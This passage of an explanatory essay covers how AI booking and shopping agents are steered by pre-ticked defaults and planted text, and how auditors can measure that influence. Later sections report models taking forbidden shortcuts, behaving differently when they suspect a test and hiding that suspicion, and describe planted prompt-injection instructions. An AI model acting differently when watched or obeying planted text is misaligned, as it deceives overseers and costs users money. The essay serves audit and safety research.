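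The model is a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast. It assumes three products, no production costs, a fixed commission, and that every shopper uses the AI. Its agent is also much better than real ones, which respond to badges and position on the page. But the model shows that testing whether an agent picks the best product at today's prices can miss a real cost, since prices may change once many people use agents.

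### What the law covers

The best evidence of what a default is worth to a company comes from the US government's case against Google over internet search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there. Bing, the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches on Edge, although some Edge users may prefer Microsoft's products.

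In September 2025, the judge in the US antitrust case over Google's search engine barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute that search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini assistant, but let it keep paying for default placement. He later limited default deals to one year. Other companies can therefore compete for default placement more often, but users may still get the assistant whose developer paid for it.

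Article 22 of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to get the customer's express consent to any extra payment. If the trader instead used a preselected option that the customer had to reject, such as the ticked insurance box, the customer can get the money back. The rule makes no exception for bookings made with software, so the airline in the Lisbon example would owe a refund of €24, but the user would have to notice the charge first.

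The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies. Its definition of ranking includes the prominence that virtual assistants give to products. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a popular shopping assistant isn't automatically covered.

In October 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on matters such as fair ranking. The decision covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. Since April 2025, the CMA has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

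The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against designs that steer people. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that the company had enrolled millions of customers in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The settlement required Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

These consumer cases concern people who saw a misleading page. When an agent does the shopping, a shop could show people an honest page but send the agent a data feed with a false "Overall Pick" badge, which the buyer would never see. The buyer would still lose money because of a false statement, which is a good argument for treating the false badge as deception. Proving it would require a record of what the shop sent to the agent, and most users don't have one.

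### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | Whom it serves | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the budget and any approvals | The user | Everything they wrote or approved |
| Model developer | Training, and with it the agent's unprompted picks | Its customers and its own business | The pick and a stated reason, which may not be the real one |
| Company that runs the agent | System prompt, scaffold, reasoning setting, and the connected tools and shops | Its customers and its own revenue | Usually the result, seldom the instructions |
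| Tool author | The tool's name, description and fields | Its own business and the tool's users | Sometimes the tool's name |
| Shopping platform | Which agents may enter, ranking, badges and checkout defaults | Shoppers, sellers, advertisers and itself | The page if they open it, but not the offers it left out |
| Seller | Price, title, pictures and claims | Its own sales | The public listing, which may differ from what the agent received |
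| Attacker | Text planted in pages, tool descriptions or tool results | The attacker | Usually nothing until something goes wrong |

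## How to audit who is steering an agent

An auditor can find out who is steering an agent by changing one party's text at a time and measuring how the agent's choices shift. When an airline, a tool author and a model developer all influence one purchase, a record of the agent's clicks does not show which of them changed the outcome. A competent team could do this audit with a few thousand runs per model.

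Take the payment page from the Lisbon booking, rebuilt so that the agent must submit one of two options. Option A is "Add travel insurance (€24)" and option B is "No insurance". Then

Default effect = P(choose A, when A is the default) − P(choose A, when B is the default)

If the agent buys insurance in 80% of runs when the page preselects it and in 40% when the page preselects "No insurance", the default effect is 40 percentage points. Both rates are for buying insurance, so subtracting one from the other cancels out insurance's ordinary appeal to the agent.

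With two options, the default effect equals the net pull of A plus the net pull of B. For example, if an agent buys insurance 60% of the time when nothing is preselected, 80% when buying is preselected and 40% when declining is preselected, each net pull is 20 points and the default effect is 40. The choice of measure therefore matters when comparing studies. The net pull of about 42 points in Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop corresponds to a default effect of about 84.

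### The conditions to compare

An arm is one version of the page or the request. The two default arms give the size of the effect, and the others help explain it.

| Arm | What the agent sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No default | Neither option selected | What the agent picks unprompted |
| Mention only | Neither selected, but a line elsewhere mentions travel insurance | Whether reading about an option is enough |
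| A as default | "Add travel insurance" selected | With the next arm, the default effect |
| B as default | "No insurance" selected | With the previous arm, the default effect |
| Random default | Either option selected, with a note that a coin toss chose it | How much of the effect depends on reading the default as advice |
| Reversed order | The two options swapped | Whether position explains the choice |
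| Other wordings | "Selected", "pre-filled" or "we suggest" | Whether the result holds beyond one sentence |
| Stated preference | The user says they want no insurance, or that they want it | Whether the default overrides the user |

The software can pick the order and wording at random for each run, which spreads them evenly over the other arms, so neither needs separate runs. The random-default and stated-preference arms each need two versions, one for each option. In the stated-preference arm, the page should preselect the option the user does not want. That makes eight arms, or 3,200 runs at 400 runs per arm.

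Published experiments already contain most of these parts, such as Montero-Porras and colleagues' four wordings and Jhang's random defaults. In ABxLab, Cherep and colleagues removed products with phrases such as "top-rated" in their titles, because that praise would have mixed with the effect of the sentences they were testing.

The auditor should fix the arms, the outcome and the rules for discarding runs before looking at any results. Unfinished runs need particular care, because a crash before the payment page is not evidence that the agent resisted steering. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026), 71 of 700 jobs failed repeatedly because the models' answers did not fit the required format. Usman set those results aside and, before inspecting any choices, collected every decision again in a format that forced a valid answer.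 Dropping the 71 jobs could have biased the results, because the models that failed might also have been the ones that chose differently.

### What the choice costs the user

The default effect measures influence, and a separate measure is needed for harm:

Loss = value of the best available option − value of the option chosen

An option's value is what it is worth to this user minus its price. A traveller who already has an annual policy gains nothing from the airline's insurance, so buying it is a loss of €24. For a traveller who values the cover at exactly €24, the loss is zero whichever option the agent picks.

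The harm from a default is the average loss with that default minus the average loss with no default. Suppose the agent books for the traveller with the annual policy and buys the unneeded €24 insurance in 10% of runs with no default, 60% with insurance preselected and 5% with "No insurance" preselected. The average losses are €2.40, €14.40 and €1.20. The airline's default costs this traveller an average of €12 per booking, since the agent would lose €2.40 even without it. The opposite default would save €1.20.

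To calculate a loss, the auditor has to know what the user wants, so the task should state it. Buying insurance should be the better choice in some tasks, the worse choice in others, and as good as declining it in the rest. If insurance were always the worse choice, an agent that refused every extra would get a perfect score, even though it would leave a traveller who needed cover without it. For the first two kinds of task, the auditor can adapt the tests by Allouah and colleagues that have one correct option.

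A correct choice can also depend on luck. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, describe an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, along with an outdated memory and an untrusted note naming other recipients. The agent may use the right address, but if the directory lookup fails, it may send the contract to a recipient named in the note.

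To find such cases, Liao and colleagues ran each task three times, first with all the evidence, then without one valid piece, and then without that piece or any of the unauthorised competing text. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right in the first and third runs but wrong in the second. The tasks were built to be difficult and the models were open-weight, so this figure does not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. An auditor of the Lisbon agent could similarly remove the traveller's saved profile and check whether the ticked box then determines the agent's choice.

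### How many runs

An agent's choices vary from run to run, so a small difference between two arms may be chance. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). To tell 50% from 60%,

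n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The auditor should first decide how small an effect would matter to users, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 91 runs per arm, while telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

Testing many models also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tested 20 models at the 5% significance level would expect one false alarm even if every model ignored defaults. Usman applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, none of the 18 effects in the full-length test of OpenAI's Codex agents was significant.

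### Why repeated runs are not independent evidence

The formula assumes that every run is an independent draw from the situations the auditor cares about. If all 385 runs use the same insurance page, the result may be precise for that page but not for others. Some models also put nearly all their probability on one answer, in which case nearly all 385 runs will repeat that answer.

Suppose an auditor tests ten products, with 385 runs per arm for each. Two products show a default effect of 50 points and the other eight show none, so the average is 10. If the auditor treats all 3,850 runs per arm as independent, the 95% interval is about 8 to 12 points. But the audit has only ten products, and their effects have a standard deviation of 21 points. The standard error of the average is therefore

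21.1 / √10 ≈ 6.7 points

and the interval for products in general runs from about −5 to 25. Another ten products might include none like the first two, or five.

Testing more products helps much more than repeating tests on the same ones. With products that vary this much, an auditor could detect an average effect of 10 points by testing about 400 products once in each arm. Testing each product 11 times per arm would take only about 70 products, but about 760 runs per arm. Even with unlimited repeats, the auditor would need about 35 products.

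Wording raises the same difficulty, since a result from one sentence repeated 385 times is evidence only about that sentence. The statistical analysis has to treat related runs as a group. Cherep and colleagues used standard errors that allow for clusters of related trials. Liao and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, along with every model's results on them, rather than single answers.

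### Dividing the influence between two parties

Suppose the agent books flights through a tool whose author earns a commission on insurance. The tool's description is either plain ("Books flights") or promotional ("Books flights with trusted travel protection"). The airline controls the default and the tool author controls the description, so the auditor tests all four combinations. The table gives invented probabilities that the agent buys the insurance.

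| | Plain description | Promotional description |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance preselected | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "No insurance" preselected | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Preselecting insurance adds 40 points with the plain description and 20 with the promotional one, an average of 30. Using the promotional description instead of the plain one adds 15 points when insurance is preselected and 35 when it is not, an average of 25.

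Together, the two changes raise the probability by 55 percentage points, from 0.40 to 0.95. An auditor who changed the default first would credit the airline with 40 points and the tool author with the remaining 15. Changing the description first would give the tool author 35 and the airline 20. Neither order is more correct, so a fair division averages them, giving the airline 30 points and the tool author 25. Each party's average is called its Shapley value, and these values always add up to the total change.

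A traveller who doesn't need the €24 insurance loses an average of €9.60 when neither the airline nor the tool author promotes it, and €22.80 when both do. The airline accounts for €7.20 of the €13.20 increase and the tool author for €6. The original €9.60 must have other causes, perhaps the model, the system prompt or a vague request.

The two influences have separate effects of 40 and 35 points, which add up to 75, but their combined effect is 55, so they overlap by 20 points. In this example, the overlap comes mostly from the ceiling at 100%, so it is little evidence that each party's text weakens the other's. The default multiplies the odds of buying insurance by 6 with the plain description (from 0.67 to 4) and by 6.3 with the promotional one (from 3 to 19), so its effect on the odds is about the same with either description.

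The overlap is also harder to measure than the averages. With 400 independent runs in each cell, the standard error is about 2 points for the default's average effect and about 4 points for the overlap, so measuring the overlap equally well would take four times as many runs.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against planted instructions, uses a similar test while an agent is working. It replays a decision with either the user's real request or a neutral substitute, and with the tool's returned text either intact or cleaned. If the agent still tries to make a payment after the user's request is replaced, but no longer does once the tool's text is cleaned, that text probably caused the attempt.

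Each additional party doubles the number of combinations. Liao and colleagues scored all 256 combinations of the eight separate pieces of text in their tasks. Testing them all is practical when the auditor can read the model's probabilities, but less so when each combination needs hundreds of complete bookings. A commercial audit would usually have to cover only the two or three parties most likely to matter.

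These shares describe causes, not blame. If the company that runs the agent could have prevented the whole loss by adding "remove extras the user did not request" to the system prompt, it may bear some responsibility even though that prompt never changed during the test.

### Recording who wrote what

An auditor can vary a party's text only if someone has recorded which text came from that party. The log should contain the exact text that reached the model, who wrote it, and anyone who altered it on the way. A saved web address is not enough, because pages change and the scaffold may rewrite them.

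| Text the model received | Author | Who else shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday" | User | Nobody |
| "Complete bookings without asking about small sums" | Company that runs the agent | Nobody |
| "Books flights with trusted travel protection" | Tool author | The tool directory, if it edits descriptions |
| "Travel insurance, €24 (selected)" | Airline | The scaffold, which turned a ticked box into the word "selected" |
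| "Glad I took the insurance!" | A reviewer | The airline, which chose where to show the review |

The log should also record the model's version and reasoning setting, the order of the texts, and anything the scaffold left out. A digital fingerprint of each text makes later changes easy to detect.

Liao and colleagues add a label for whether a text has the authority to settle a particular decision. An airline's page can settle the price of insurance, for example, but not whether the traveller wants it. Applying these labels takes judgment. When three outside annotators labelled a sample independently, their agreement was 67% across four possible labels and 85% on whether a text was an unauthorised competitor. An audit should therefore use written rules for authority and have more than one person apply them.

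With those labels, an auditor can keep a sentence the same and change only its stated source. Liao and colleagues did this with 450 tasks. A sentence that contradicted the correct action lowered the model's score for that action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when its source was labelled trusted, and by 1.10 when its source was labelled untrusted. Text marked as untrusted therefore still had about half as much influence as text marked as trusted. The source was stated only in a line of the prompt, so the result may not carry over to systems that track sources in some other way. For the insurance box, the equivalent test would compare "ticked by the airline" with "ticked by the traveller".

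### Replaying real sessions

Invented tasks may differ from what users ask for, so an auditor can instead replay a recorded session, keeping everything up to the decision the same except for one text. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), on how agents manage long contexts, explains that rerunning the entire task is less useful because the new run may take another path for reasons unrelated to the change. The paper's method therefore samples the next action several times from the original context and several times from the edited one.

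*Bridge Evidence* (2026) traces later effects by deleting one document from an agent's search results, keeping the earlier steps as logged and letting the session continue. It attributes any later difference to the deletion, but if the agent's choices vary by chance, the deletion may not be the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses this by adding a placebo. It replays both the agent's original action and the changed one from the same point, and continues each five times.

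Replaying the unchanged page as a placebo can make a large difference to the estimated effect of a default. Suppose a customer complains that an agent bought unwanted insurance through a pre-ticked box. The auditor replays the payment page 20 times unchanged, and the agent buys the insurance 14 times (70%). In 20 replays with the box unticked, it buys the insurance 5 times (25%), so the tick accounts for 45 percentage points. Comparing the 25% with the logged session, where the purchase counts as 100%, would give 75 points. This overestimate is likely whenever auditors pick sessions because something went wrong, so they should also replay sessions chosen at random.

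Replays work best when the environment behaves the same way each time. *ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly. A live airline site would fail this check as soon as a fare changed. A recording also has no page to show if the agent clicks something new. On live sites, auditors can limit the replay to the next decision or build a working copy of the checkout with payment switched off. Recorded sessions contain names, addresses and travel plans, so the company needs its customers' permission or a way to remove those details.

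### Screening many models and retesting them

Fully auditing every model and task would be expensive, so Usman tested whether a short audit could show which models and tasks to examine. Models read either five posts favouring office work or five favouring remote work, then made six workplace decisions. Usman used the difference between the two groups' decisions to predict what would happen after models read 45 different posts. Usman settled on the method before testing three new model families.

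Across 18 combinations of model and decision, the short test ranked the effects well (a rank correlation of 0.855). It correctly flagged nine combinations as susceptible but missed four others. A positive result was therefore a good reason to investigate, but a negative one did not show that a model was safe. The experiment covered one topic and tested document selection rather than defaults, so an auditor would need to check that a short default test predicts as well. A sensible plan would be to fully audit every flagged combination and a random sample of the rest.

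Audit results also go out of date, as the Gemini updates during Allouah and colleagues' study showed. An auditor should repeat a fixed set of tests after every announced change to the model, system prompt, scaffold or tools, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones.

Detecting a change in the default effect between two versions takes more runs than detecting the effect itself, because each effect is already a difference between two arms. Distinguishing a 10-point effect from a 20-point one takes roughly 770 runs per arm for each version, about twice the earlier number. Testing both versions on the same products removes some of the noise. The auditor should also keep some products secret, since a developer could train a model to untick the boxes in a published test.

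### Untested wordings and closed doors

Montero-Porras and colleagues argue that any certificate based on a finite set of prompts is "incomplete by construction", since an untested wording may affect the agent differently. An audit can still support a limited claim if the wordings come from a defined source. If an auditor draws 30 wordings at random from real checkout pages and the agent behaves well with all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the wordings on such pages would cause trouble. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of wordings tested, so testing 300 wordings with no failures would lower it to 1%.

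That guarantee fails against a seller who tries thousands of sentences and keeps the one that steers the agent. The auditor therefore needs to run such a search too, and report the wording that steers the agent most.

Lack of access can also limit an audit. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, so auditors have to use saved copies of its pages, which don't show how Amazon ranks products for a particular visitor. An outside team can run every arm of the default test through an ordinary customer account with the agent, but without the system prompt it can't separate the influence of the model's developer from that of the company running the agent.

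Auditors of an agent's defaults could get access to system prompts and session logs through the kind of agreement that AI safety evaluators are now negotiating with developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests. The pilot covers deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

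Developers already publish some related results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. A good score on those tests is weak evidence that an agent resists defaults, because a box ticked by default contains no instruction for a filter to catch, and the airline is entitled to put text on its own page.

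### Models that suspect a test

An audit is useful only if the agent behaves during the test as it would at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to Ifeng Tech, a Chinese news site that summarised the findings in December 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

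A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of the size or direction of that change. The card reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but readers can't tell what the model would have done without that awareness.

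In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one task.

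*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, with correct and incorrect objectives shifting the results in opposite directions. This may partly explain the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because an agent that reads a line about measuring "agent behaviour" gets a hint of the objective as well as learning that it is being tested. The models and tasks also differed between the two.

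An agent that detects that a page is testing for unwanted extras might clear every box in the test but leave them ticked in real use. Comparing the arms of a default audit would not cancel out this bias, because the agent would be responding less to the default itself. The auditor can check for this by rerunning the two default arms with an added sentence stating that the test measures whether agents buy unrequested insurance. If the default effect falls from 40 points to 5, the model can resist the default when it is told the purpose, and the auditor has to find out how often it detects the purpose without being told.

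Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only partly. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 notes that the model sometimes recognizes a test without saying so. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

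An agent has less reason to suspect a test in a real session. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. A company that runs a booking agent could go further and randomise the default in a small share of live bookings. Its scaffold would show the model a ticked insurance box in half of those bookings and a clear one in the other half, whatever the airline's page shows. Before payment, the software would show the traveller the insurance charge and ask whether to keep it. The company would record the agent's choice before the traveller answered, so it could measure the default effect without making travellers pay €24 for insurance they didn't want.
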